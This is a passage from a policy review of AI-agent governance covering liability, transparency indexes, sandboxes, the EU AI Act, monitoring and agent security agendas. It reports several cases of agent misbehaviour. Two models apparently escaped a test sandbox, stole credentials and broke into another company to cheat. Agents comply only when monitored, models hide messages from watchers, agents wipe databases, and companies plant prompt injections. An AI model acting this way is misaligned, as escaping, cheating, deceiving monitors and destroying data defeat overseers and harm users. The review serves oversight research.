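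CSET's workshop left open which legal standard courts should apply. Consumer technology companies have mostly made their money through targeted advertising, and Joshi adds the question of what duty of care they would owe to users whose agents rely on the same business model. CDT returned to the subject in January 2026 with a report arguing that advertising gives AI companies a reason to maximize both engagement and data collection.

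Developers can answer part of this without waiting for courts or legislators. A company could promise in its terms to refund any purchase that its agent made without the required approval. That would have covered the eggs, but it wouldn't help with a wrong diagnosis or emotional harm, where the loss is harder to measure and several companies may have contributed to it.

### What developers publish

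Joshi claims that developers' documentation adds little clarity. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, describe an agent's capabilities and safety tests but give little evidence for their assurances, and others publish nothing. The two editions of the AI Agent Index offer different ways to check this claim.

For the first edition, Casper and colleagues collected public information on 67 systems available at the end of 2024. They filled in a 33-field card for each system, covering subjects such as its tools, guardrails and evaluations, and sent drafts to the developers, 36% of whom replied. Developers had published documentation for 70% of the systems, code for 49%, a formal safety policy for 19.4%, results of internal safety evaluations for 7.5%, and results of external safety evaluations for 9%.

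AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* reports that fewer than 20% of developers had a formal safety policy, but the figure is for 13 of 67 systems, and some developers had more than one system. The sample also includes 18 academic projects, and few people would expect a university lab to have a formal safety policy for research code. Even if all 13 policies came from companies, they would cover only 27% of the 49 commercial systems.

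Staufer and colleagues chose fewer and more prominent agents for the second edition, which describes agents as they were at the end of 2025. An agent had to plan and act with little supervision, change things in its environment, and handle varied tasks. It also needed either an important developer, such as one valued at $1 billion or more, or a lot of public interest. Thirty agents qualified, and the researchers recorded 45 fields for each. Developers replied about at most seven of the agents, and only four developers made substantive comments.

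No public information was found for 135 of 240 safety fields (56%). The share was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The developers Moonshot and Manus had information in one field each.

The results bear on some of Joshi's subjects much more than others:

| Subject | What Staufer and colleagues found for the 30 agents | What a user still couldn't learn |
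|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 have documented defenses against prompt injection, and 9 have documented isolation from other systems | How often attacks succeed |
| User control | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and 4 that act autonomously have none | How often an agent skips a required approval |
| Identification | 21 have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, and 6 present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers | Which visitors to a website are agents |
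| Responsibility | 15 refer to a company safety framework, and 23 have no information on outside testing | Who pays for a mistake |

The six categories of information in the second edition do not include human-like design. Memory falls under technical capabilities, but that classification doesn't determine what a company may do with the memories.

The rise from 19.4% of systems with a safety policy to 50% with a safety framework probably does not reflect progress, or at least does not prove it. The second sample favors large companies, which are more likely to have such a framework, and excludes the small projects that lowered the first figure. A company-wide framework also provides little information about a particular agent. Only four agents had their own safety report: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

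The evidence supports Joshi's claim for most of the industry. The claim fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since they were among the most thorough reporters by the end of 2025. But Joshi's complaint about them was that they gave assurances without evidence, which a count of filled fields can't test. HubSpot, for example, says that its Breeze agents went through penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Both editions also rely on public information, so an empty field may mean that a company did the work but didn't publish it, though the difference hardly matters to a user choosing an agent.

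### Data protection inside organizations

In the Future of Privacy Forum's April 2025 brief, Daniel Berrick gives advice on four sets of problems to lawyers and privacy officers at organizations that build or deploy agents.

- Data and security: an agent that takes screenshots to fill a shopping cart can capture intimate details. Developers can process data on the user's own device where possible, and stop the screenshots while the user types a password.
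- Accuracy: a mistake on an official form may misrepresent the person it describes. Organizations can restrict an unreliable agent to reading, so that it can check a bank balance but not move money.
- Alignment: an agent may decide that it needs to share sensitive data to finish a task. Berrick notes that research on alignment has focused more on safety than on privacy.
- Explanation and oversight: a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached a decision. Organizations can require approval at key points and train employees not to approve everything automatically.

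Berrick's piece is more practical than Joshi's essay. A privacy officer could turn its advice on screenshots into a supplier requirement the same day. Berrick also gives a good example of an agent putting its task ahead of its user's interests, by accepting a website's cookies so that it can continue.

The records an organization needs to oversee an agent may themselves count as personal data, so the conflict between visibility and privacy that CSET's workshop described comes up here too. The brief leaves each organization to decide how much to record.

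Berrick mostly assumes that an organization wants to protect people's data and needs to know how, but some companies may profit from not protecting it.

### A duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues start from that possibility. Their main example is Amazon, which in April 2025 introduced "Buy for Me," an agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. In May 2026 Amazon merged it into Alexa for Shopping, which uses a shopper's shopping history, preferences and audio data. Amazon has reasons to keep shoppers in its app, to collect data on their purchases from competitors, and to favor its advertisers. It doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against others.

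They present no evidence that the agent has steered anyone, but argue that users couldn't detect steering because they don't see the options an agent rejected. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* separates this problem from alignment with what humans intend. The same problem could arise with John's financial adviser in the IAPS guide.

The proposed remedy is a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The law would place it on the companies that build and run an agent, because the agent itself has no legal personhood and no money to pay damages. Agency law provides the model, but Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect courts to extend it to these companies without new legislation. The duty would include four obligations:

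- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- Don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

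The exception for consent weakens the rule on data. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure fails because people lack the time, attention or alternatives to act on it. Consent forms have the same problem. If a company can ask users for permission to train models on their purchases when they first open the app, most will probably agree without reading. The ban on steering is stronger because a company can't avoid it by getting users to sign a form.

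It is also unclear how soon the duty would apply to Amazon. The proposal would start with sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe duties to patients and clients. Starting there is sensible, but it leaves out shopping and travel, which provide the brief's clearest examples.

The duty also would not cover everyone who tries to bias an agent. Microsoft's researchers found 31 companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The instructions were for AI systems to remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products first. These companies don't build or run the user's agent, so they would owe the user no loyalty. Stopping them requires defenses against prompt injection.

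Enforcement would be hard because users would rarely notice a breach, and the loss would usually be too small to sue over. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, and want Congress to limit agents to the data that each task requires. Incident reports would reveal an agent that deletes a user's email, but they are less likely to reveal quiet favoritism, because the company would have to report on its own business model. Outside tests that compare an agent's recommendations with the available alternatives would probably work better.

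### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Joshi, Berrick and the Stanford researchers all look for ways to make agents safer to use. Mitchell and colleagues, four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers should not build one kind at all. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model decides:

| What the model does | Name | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
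| Produces text without affecting what the program does next | Simple processor | Everything |
| Chooses between paths that a programmer wrote | Router | How each path works |
| Chooses a tool and what to enter into it | Tool call | What the tools do |
| Decides whether to continue and which step comes next | Multi-step agent | Which tools exist |
| Writes new code and runs it | Fully autonomous agent | Nothing |

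They then go through 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy, safety and equity, and ask how giving the model more control affects each one. Some benefits grow along with the risks, since a more autonomous agent can do more for its user and save more time. They find that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow. Programmers can block a multi-step agent from contacting strangers because they wrote all of its tools, but an agent that writes its own code might find a way to contact them that nobody foresaw. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

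Their evidence consists of product marketing, news reports and earlier research. They did not measure harm at each level, so their claim that risk rises steadily is a reasoned judgment. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people found the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions, but a much weaker one against letting an agent write its own code for a low-stakes task such as sorting a spreadsheet.

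The bigger difficulty is the definition of a fully autonomous agent. In the table of levels, it is one that writes and runs new code, which includes Claude Code and similar products that many programmers use every day. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define it as one that does so "beyond predefined constraints," which might exclude an agent that runs its code in an isolated environment. The proposal would mean withdrawing some of the most widely used agents under the first definition, but under the second it would forbid something few companies would publicly say they want.

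The narrower reading still has some force, because constraints can fail. In the incident that IAPS called a warning shot, two of OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment, stole credentials and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. OpenAI had not set out to build an agent without constraints. The important question in such a case is whether the constraints would hold, which the level in the table doesn't show. Mitchell and colleagues recommend new methods for verifying that agents stay within their limits, and that recommendation has held up better than the levels.

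Mitchell and colleagues consider two reasons for building fully autonomous systems. Some researchers think these systems would help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over any such system. That reply is persuasive if control has few drawbacks, but they don't discuss tasks in which waiting for a person makes the result worse, such as stopping a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds.

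Joshi mentions calls to halt highly autonomous agents but thinks market dynamics make a halt unlikely, with billions of dollars at stake. This prediction held in 2025. By the end of the year, Staufer and colleagues rated browser agents and deployed business agents at the top of their autonomy scale, where the user mainly observes. But an unlikely halt could still be a good idea, and Joshi doesn't argue otherwise.

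Joshi preferred to build in protections during the "narrow window" before wide adoption. Genasci Smith and colleagues made much the same appeal 16 months later, citing smartphones as a warning. Early versions of the iPhone and Android software left users' data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google gave people direct control over what they shared only after several years, a series of scandals and action by the FTC, and by then an industry of data brokers had grown up around phone apps.

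## Partnership on AI's research agenda

Joshi and the Stanford researchers wanted protections in place before agents became widespread. In September 2025, Pratt and Khan argued that policymakers had time to prepare, because poor reliability and security were holding back adoption. But they recommended using that time to gather evidence, since nobody yet knew enough about how people would use agents or what the effects would be.

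### Twelve questions

Pratt and Khan name three requirements for governing agents: foundational understanding (knowing what the technology is and which rules already apply to it), impact assessment (estimating its benefits and risks), and intervention evaluation (examining the measures governments could take). The 12 main questions fall under these headings, with 45 narrower questions beneath them. The last column of this table is inferred from the wording of each question.

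| Requirement | Main question | Where most of the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | How do agents differ from existing AI systems? | Public tests and documentation |
| Understanding | Which existing laws and policies are relevant? | Statutes and court rulings |
| Understanding | How are different jurisdictions responding? | Government publications |
| Impact | How are people likely to use agents and get access to them? | Developers' usage data, surveys |
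| Impact | How significant might the benefits be? | Trials, business and labor statistics |
| Impact | How significant might the risks be? | Incident reports, security tests |
| Impact | Where will the market correct problems by itself? | What buyers pay for and what developers build |
| Interventions | How might policymakers support innovation, for example with regulatory sandboxes? | Results of existing sandboxes |
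| Interventions | How might they bring in visibility, documentation and monitoring after release? | Pilots with developers and deployers |
| Interventions | How might they encourage or design infrastructure for governing agents? | Adoption of agent IDs and protocols |
| Interventions | How might they bring in licensing, audits and assurance? | Experience in finance and aviation |
| Interventions | How might they use supply and demand to encourage beneficial adoption? | Government purchasing, subsidy programs |

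A government could answer the first three questions largely from public documents. The questions about impact are harder to answer because companies hold much of the data.

The five questions about interventions all begin "How might policymakers," which skips the question of whether to intervene. For example, policymakers have to decide whether agents need licenses before working out how to license them, and that decision depends on how large the risks are. The five questions also don't mention liability, although the one about existing law could cover it. CSET's workshop gave liability much more attention.

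### From a question to a decision

Research on the question about markets, for example, could help a government decide which tools to fund. A government wastes money if it pays for tools that companies would have built anyway, but if it waits for tools that companies will never build, nobody provides them.

GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* divides agent infrastructure into three kinds. One helps users control agents, another helps agents deal with websites and other digital services, and the third manages systemic risks. The paper predicts that companies will build the first two because people are more likely to use agents that they can control and that get things done. Companies have less reason to build the third because buyers are less likely to choose an agent based on how much it contributes to systemic risk.

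The 2025 AI Agent Index provides weak evidence for this prediction. Most agents in the index had a documented way to pause or stop them, which users want, but most had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI, which mainly benefits other people. The evidence is weak because disclosure isn't the same as managing systemic risk, and some developers may do more than they document. Data on whether banks and insurers have started to demand incident reporting from the companies that supply their agents would be stronger evidence.

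If they haven't, a government has a good case for funding incident reporting or requiring it. It might still not want to leave user control entirely to competition, because markets correct problems that buyers can see before they pay. The shopper whose agent bought $31 eggs had a product with an approval rule, but didn't find out the rule could fail until it did.

### What a regulatory sandbox can show

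Pratt and Khan want policymakers to start with monitoring, sandboxes and testbeds, and to write prescriptive rules later. Monitoring tracks agents already in use. A testbed is an environment for repeatable experiments. A regulatory sandbox usually adds a legal arrangement, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes the typical one as regulatory oversight combined with reduced enforcement. CIPL (2025), a data policy think tank, stresses that regulators and companies work out together how a new product can meet the law.

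Britain's financial regulator introduced regulatory sandboxes for financial technology about a decade ago, and they have spread widely. The EU AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, a review of state programs, notes that the White House's AI Action Plan also mentions sandboxes.

Singapore has already run a sandbox for agents. In August 2025 three government agencies and Google began testing agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026), the project lasted about four months and covered three jobs:

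- Checking government websites: the agent found dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses that the testers had planted.
- Testing chatbots for safety: agents could do this at scale in several languages, though not without errors.
- Helping with social assistance: the agent guided applicants or social workers through complicated forms.

The sandbox also showed that hostile text could trick an agent into running an attacker's code, and that the systems that check identity and grant permissions assume the user is a person. The participants concluded that risky actions may need approval beforehand, while review afterwards can be enough for reversible actions. A regulator could use these findings, but the participants only discussed how agents from different organizations might work together.

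A sandbox is harder to run when an agent deals with several organizations, as the traveler's agent does with an airline, a hotel, a card company and an email provider. A financial regulator can relax its own rules on payments, but it can't relax the privacy regulator's rules or make a foreign ticket reseller take part. The organizers would have to replace the missing services with copies, and a copy of a reseller's website is unlikely to contain attacks that criminals haven't written yet.

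Sandbox tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 1,000 clean tasks in a sandbox can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 serious failures if a million people each used the agent once.

Agents may also behave differently outside the trial. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research suggesting that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and depart from them otherwise. It also describes how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money, and Claude promised to deliver products in person. A second attempt, with better models and another AI agent as "CEO," went much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away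 a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Although these trials weren't regulatory sandboxes, a sandbox result could be just as specific to the place and people involved.

Testbeds could fill part of the gap. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* calls the lack of realistic testbeds a bottleneck for research on agents that serve different people. The foundation wants to fund environments in which many agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory and budgets. These environments would show how agents respond to each other, but evidence about real customers and criminals has to come from monitoring after release.

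### Evidence first or rules first

The EU is the obvious place to test Pratt and Khan's advice because it wrote its rules early. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In March 2026, Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt concluded in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act was ill-suited to agents and that policymakers would "need to change course, and soon."

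They found several mismatches:

- The Act's strictest duties depend largely on a system's intended use, such as education or the administration of justice. A general agent has no single use. Draft guidelines from May 2026 narrow this gap by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough.
- High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy. That suits image recognition, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency against fairness, and often no answer is simply correct.
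- Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and must specify oversight measures for the organizations that deploy them. The Act doesn't clearly require those organizations to carry the measures out.
- Companies that make the tools agents use mostly fall outside the Act's main categories.

Someone who favors gathering evidence before regulating could see this as vindication, since lawmakers regulated a technology before they understood what it would become. They then postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. In a 2023 study, when the Act was still a draft, experts already could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

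But Gardhouse and colleagues don't recommend waiting. Their best reply is that regulators lack evidence partly because the rules are weak. Companies do most of their reporting before release, while many of an agent's risks appear only in use. Providers must report a serious incident if they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult when the harm involves a model, several tools and someone else's agent. A provider of a high-risk system must then investigate, but no specific rule requires it to report what it found. Voluntary cooperation won't reliably fill these gaps, since only AI companies can supply some of the data that participants in CSET's 2024 workshop wanted.

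The speed of progress also weakens the case for waiting. Singapore published the results of its sandbox nine months after the sandbox started. Even at the older estimate of a doubling every seven months, the length of the tasks agents can finish more than doubles in that time. Adoption problems give policymakers less time than they did in September 2025, since agents can now finish software tasks that take a person a week.

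Those who want evidence before new rules can answer that rapid change in AI makes laws outdated too, and that laws are harder to replace. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, while a sandbox can start again with newer agents in a few months. Existing law still applies in the meantime, so a government that delays new rules doesn't leave agents unregulated.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of rules alike. No sandbox is needed to show that an organization should carry out the oversight measures its supplier specifies, because the gap is visible in the text of the Act. A reporting duty produces evidence, so delaying it for lack of evidence makes little sense. Pratt and Khan warn against "prescriptive regulations," but their question about monitoring after release could easily lead to a reporting duty. Their advice is most convincing for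 technical thresholds, such as how often an agent may fail before a hospital must stop using it. Even there, governments need to decide in advance when to stop gathering evidence, for example by setting a date for a decision, because each new generation of agents would otherwise be a reason to start again.

Both approaches need skilled staff, and governments struggle to hire them. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units. METR had about 30 and worked almost entirely on the risks of agents. The AI Office paid roughly $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical jobs, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. National authorities will have to run sandboxes as well as enforce the Act, so a country that can't enforce it will probably also run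 a poor sandbox.

### Who belongs to Partnership on AI

Partnership on AI's recommendation to hold off on prescriptive rules suits companies that build agents, some of which are its members. Its policy advisory committee includes people from Apple, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as well as from CDT, the research institute Data & Society, the Brookings Institution and the OECD. Partnership on AI describes itself in *Public Policy* as "not a trade group or advocacy organization."

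Pratt and Khan drew their questions partly from discussions with partners, including civil society groups as well as companies. This doesn't show that companies shaped the conclusion, but an agenda that needs support from both Google and CDT is more likely to recommend research than a specific legal duty, because the two can support research for different reasons. The case for gathering evidence first therefore needs support other than consensus among the partners.

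### Catching failures as they happen

Partnership on AI published two companion papers in the same month. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* has 13 authors, including people from OpenAI and Microsoft, Joshi of CDT, and Withers of CNAS. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behavior as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

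Three factors determine how much monitoring an agent needs:

| Factor | More monitoring | Less monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes: how serious a failure could be | Handles sensitive financial data, affects someone's health | Summarizes text, schedules meetings |
| Reversibility: how easily someone can undo the action | Moves money, deletes records, sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances: what the agent's design lets it do | Chooses its own tools, remembers past sessions | Follows set workflows |

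The traveler's agent would need little monitoring while it compares fares and much more when it pays. The examples don't fit the table's categories neatly. The table classes a payment as irreversible, but the airline may refund the ticket. It also classes scheduling as low-stakes, although Joshi earlier described a scheduling agent that infers its user's medical conditions from their calendar. Real-time detection might miss that problem anyway, because an agent that works as designed produces no anomaly.

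According to Partnership on AI's agenda, monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm the people it alerts. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A reviewer would get about 100 false alarms for every real one and would soon learn to ignore the alarms. This is a good reason to concentrate monitoring on irreversible, high-stakes actions, where interrupting a reviewer may be worthwhile even if fairly few alarms are real.

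Companies may still prefer to restrict what their agents can do. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety program, argues that constraints work only against failures someone has predicted. Srikumar also notes that in cybersecurity, monitoring costs more when companies add it after a breach. That argument is hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting. If building monitoring early saves money, companies might do it without a law, but the savings are uncertain and the costs are immediate.

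### International law for agents

The other companion paper, *AI Agents and Global Governance* (Dias, 2025), covers cross-border harms, such as interference in elections or disruption of power grids, and violations of human rights, such as invasions of privacy. Dias looks for answers in international law, non-binding norms and bodies that can hold states to account, such as those of the United Nations, all of which predate AI.

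Under international law, governments must respect other states' sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights, including when they use or regulate agents. If a government agency's own AI agent disabled a neighbor's power grid, the neighbor could invoke these obligations without any treaty on AI. The case would be harder if a private company's agent did it, because international law doesn't bind companies directly and the neighbor would have to argue that the company's home state should have prevented the harm. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists weak enforcement and unclear liability among the remaining gaps, so the neighbor might get little even if it won that argument.

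Dias's paper partly answers Pratt and Khan's second question, about which existing laws are relevant. It also means that "evidence first" doesn't allow governments to postpone their existing duties to prevent harm until the research is done.

### Agents in the 2026 priorities

Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026*, published in February, puts agents first. The warnings it cites from 2025 include two cases in which agentic tools wiped entire databases. It also says that the gap between what AI can do and what governance can oversee is widening. This is a less optimistic view than Pratt, one of the paper's two authors, took with Khan five months earlier, when they described a window for preparation.

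The recommendations are more concrete than the 2025 questions. They include secure protocols between agents, an agreed description of who does what in the supply chain, trials of monitoring in different sectors with privacy protections, and better tests. Liability now has its own item, but it is limited to a deeper understanding of the need for liability frameworks. The list still includes controlled environments, especially for agents in public services, where Singapore had already tried them. None of the recommendations for agents sets a date for binding rules.

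Since then the organization has worked mainly on the questions about interventions. Its *Resource Library* lists five papers on AI assurance from February to May 2026, covering topics such as what would make outside assessors trustworthy and what would lead companies to hire them. In October 2026 Srikumar and Eric Mibuari returned to monitoring with *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*.

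## Security-focused agendas of 2026

Pratt and Khan wanted governments to gather evidence before writing rules for agents. In January 2026 the US government began to do that for security. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published 24 questions about securing agents and gave the public two months to answer. Several of the year's agendas either answer those questions or respond to the incidents that followed in the summer.

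### What CAISI asked

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for the inquiry. Companies may avoid agents they can't secure, which would slow adoption and reduce the economic benefit to the country. Insecure agents could also endanger critical infrastructure in the future, or contribute to disasters such as the use of chemical or biological weapons.

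The questions concern agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself." The traveler's agent qualifies if it can buy a ticket. CAISI was interested in the risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the software, and described three:

- Attacks on the model: these include prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that a model learns from.
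- Backdoors: someone deliberately plants hidden behavior in a model.
- Misbehavior without an attacker: a model that nobody has tampered with still threatens data or systems, for example because it meets the wording of its goal in a way that nobody intended.

Security usually means protection against someone trying to break in, so including misbehavior without an attacker stretches the term. It was a good decision, because the best-known incidents of the following summer involved no attacker.

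CAISI asked respondents with little time to answer nine of the 24 questions first. Those nine cover threats and how they change, security controls, existing cybersecurity guidelines, ways to assess a particular agent, and ways to restrict, reverse and monitor what agents do. The other 15 include the questions about which research and which government action are most urgent, about groups of agents, and about people who deal with an agent that someone else is using. Privacy comes up once in the 24 questions, as a possible obstacle to monitoring.

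In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people who answer a request about agent security already think the issue matters.

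### How CNAS separates agents from other software

Hayum and colleagues, who sent CAISI their reply on the last day, March 9, begin by comparing agents with ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code, fix them and confirm that the fault is gone. An agent's behavior comes from billions of numbers inside a model, and the same input can lead to different actions. A developer who retrains the model can't easily confirm that a weakness is gone in every situation. A hijacked agent is also harder to detect, because its output may be only slightly wrong.

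They then compare agents with chatbots. Agents act alone and get less oversight. Because they also collect their own inputs and may keep a memory between sessions, attackers have more openings. One chatbot's output reaches another only if a person copies it across, but agents can read each other's output directly or share a memory, so one hijacked agent can pass the attack on.

Hayum and colleagues admit that the distinction isn't sharp, since a chatbot that can search the web already takes in material its user didn't supply.

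They conclude that an agent's security risk depends on its deployment as well as its model, so two agents built on the same model can pose very different risks. A coding agent that runs on a company's own machines and takes instructions only from trusted employees is much less exposed than a customer service agent that reads email and browses the web. They list ten features of a deployment for security teams to check, including input channels, stored memory, permissions, isolation, monitoring and the reversibility of actions. They warn that a weakness in one can undermine strength in another, but give no method for weighing them. A hospital with excellent logs and poor isolation would still have to judge for itself whether its agent is safe enough.

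A May 2025 study of agents and cybersecurity by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead divides the subject by the parts of an agent: perception, reasoning, action and memory. This is useful to a developer looking for the weak part of a product, while the CNAS list is more useful to an organization deciding where to deploy the product and what to connect it to.

### Limits outside the model

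Hayum and colleagues do not expect developers to eliminate prompt injection through training. They cite research on 12 defenses whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. When attackers could adapt to each defense, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. This is a reason to be careful with figures such as the 88% block rate that Joshi discussed.

The software around an agent can limit the damage from hostile text. In one design, a planner writes the agent's steps as fixed code before the agent reads anything untrusted. A separate component then carries out each step with only the tools that step needs. If the plan is to read Bob's email and send him a reply, hostile text in the email can't add a step, but it might still cause the agent to send the reply to a different address. A further safeguard tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a rule, such as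 one requiring the address to be in the user's contacts. Ordinary code does the checking, so instructions in the text can't override the rule.

The design has drawbacks. Someone has to write good rules, and a rule about addresses is much easier to write than one that detects a misleading summary. A fixed plan is also less useful when circumstances change. If the flight to Lisbon sells out during the task, the agent can't simply rearrange the trip.

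Human approval is the last layer of defense. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that takes 50 actions and shows its user three of them, which gives only an illusion of oversight. They want developers to set default criteria for when agents ask for approval, because agents may choose the wrong moments to ask and most users won't write their own policies.

### Problems between agents

Hayum and colleagues describe five security problems that appear only when agents deal with each other, and ask CAISI to work on each:

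| Problem | Evidence or example | What they want CAISI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict and miscoordination | Only two of 15 models managed shared resources sustainably | Study realistic interactions at speed and scale |
| Cascading failures | The 2010 flash crash | Test how networks of agents cope with sudden changes |
| Secret collusion | Models hid messages in ordinary text while equally capable systems watched | Study collusion and ways to reduce it |
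| Spreading attacks | In a simulation, an attack on one agent reached a million | Study how attacks spread in realistic conditions |
| Verification | Google's protocol for communication between agents protects the connection but gives no information about the agents | Help to develop open standards for agent identity |

The first three problems overlap with the failures that Hammond and colleagues classified in 2025. In the simulation of a spreading attack, the attack reached all million agents after 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. That is not much slower than the fastest possible spread in pairs, in which the number of infected agents would double each round and pass a million after 20 rounds. But the simulation paired agents at random, and most real agents deal with far fewer strangers.

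Verification is the most practical item. A developer or cloud provider could sign a statement identifying the model an agent runs on and, for some products, its scaffolding, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. This doesn't work for agents that people run on their own computers, because the operator can change any part and misdescribe it. Hayum and colleagues reply that shutting such agents out of trusted networks may be an advantage. They don't discuss in that reply the people who run an agent at home to keep their data away from companies, who would also be shut out.

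### What CNAS recommended in March

Several recommendations are about detecting problems. Hayum and colleagues want a shared list of suspicious agent behaviors, modeled on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. Cloud companies could then agree on what to look for and when to raise an alarm. Hayum and colleagues also want CAISI to study "cyberautonomy," an agent's ability to keep operating without a human principal, and to watch how agents behave on platforms such as OpenClaw.

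Their proposal on records partly resolves the choice between visibility and privacy that CSET's workshop had left open. AI providers would keep data about how agents behave, but not the content of what users wrote, for a minimum period such as 30 days, and could use it only to identify incidents and manage risk. This is a sensible compromise, although behavioral data can be revealing too. For example, a record that an agent visited a cancer clinic's booking page three times reveals a good deal about the user even without the text.

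The guidelines would be voluntary, and Hayum and colleagues concede that providers have incentives not to follow them. Some providers attract business customers by promising to store nothing, and a voluntary minimum gives them little reason to stop. Hayum and colleagues don't rank their recommendations, but the AI security company Irregular has published an agenda that does.

### IST on who is responsible

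In late 2025, IST held a workshop in Washington with lawyers, former officials, technologists and researchers. According to IST, participants saw security as the most urgent issue because organizations still rely on guardrails in the model, even though an agent can also move data and carry out transactions. They disagreed about whether attackers were already using sophisticated agents.

They also thought focusing on developers and deployers might be too narrow. They wanted to share responsibility among those who build agents, those who integrate them into other products, the platforms where agents act, and end-users. For the Lisbon trip, these would be the agent's developer, a travel app that connected it to a payment system, the airline's website, and the traveler.

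When several parties share responsibility, each can blame the others, so the group saw value in defining each one's responsibilities beforehand, for example through strict liability. That decision would change how people use agents. An airline that has to pay for mistaken bookings will demand strict identification and limit what agents can do on its site, while a traveler who has to pay will hesitate to let an agent buy anything. A reasonable approach would be to hold each party liable for the failures it could most easily have prevented. The travel app would be liable for a missing approval step, and the airline for hostile text on its own pages.

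Tang and Saadé's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, an April 2026 white paper from IST, treats identity, responsibility and security as connected challenges. Its main conclusions focus less on security than on identity, evaluation and the law on delegated authority. The paper recommends recording how authority passes from a person to an agent and from one agent to another, so that investigators can reconstruct who allowed what. It also recommends permissions that can change. For example, an agent allowed to spend up to $500 could lose that permission after an unusual payment, even if no one has proved a fault.

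Their evaluation proposal is less developed. They would convert an agent's autonomy, tools and memory into "trust impact scores" that reflect how much a failure would damage confidence in people and institutions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades were already hard to apply consistently, and public trust is harder to measure than whether an agent can move a physical object.

Microsoft funded the work. Sharing responsibility beyond builders could help Microsoft as a developer of AI products, but it would also give it new obligations as a platform, so its commercial interests are mixed.

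### Agents as attackers

CAISI's request excluded the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A May 2026 report on offensive cyber agents covers that subject and sorts what governments and companies can do into four broad tasks: delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, defend likely targets, detect hostile agents and disrupt their operations.

This classification suits a different problem from the ones CSET and IAPS had in mind. Approval steps and activity logs help when the person running an agent wants it to behave. A criminal will switch them off, so the burden falls on everyone else. Of the tasks, delay depends most on AI developers, and it resembles the "differential access" strategy in the later IAPS reports.

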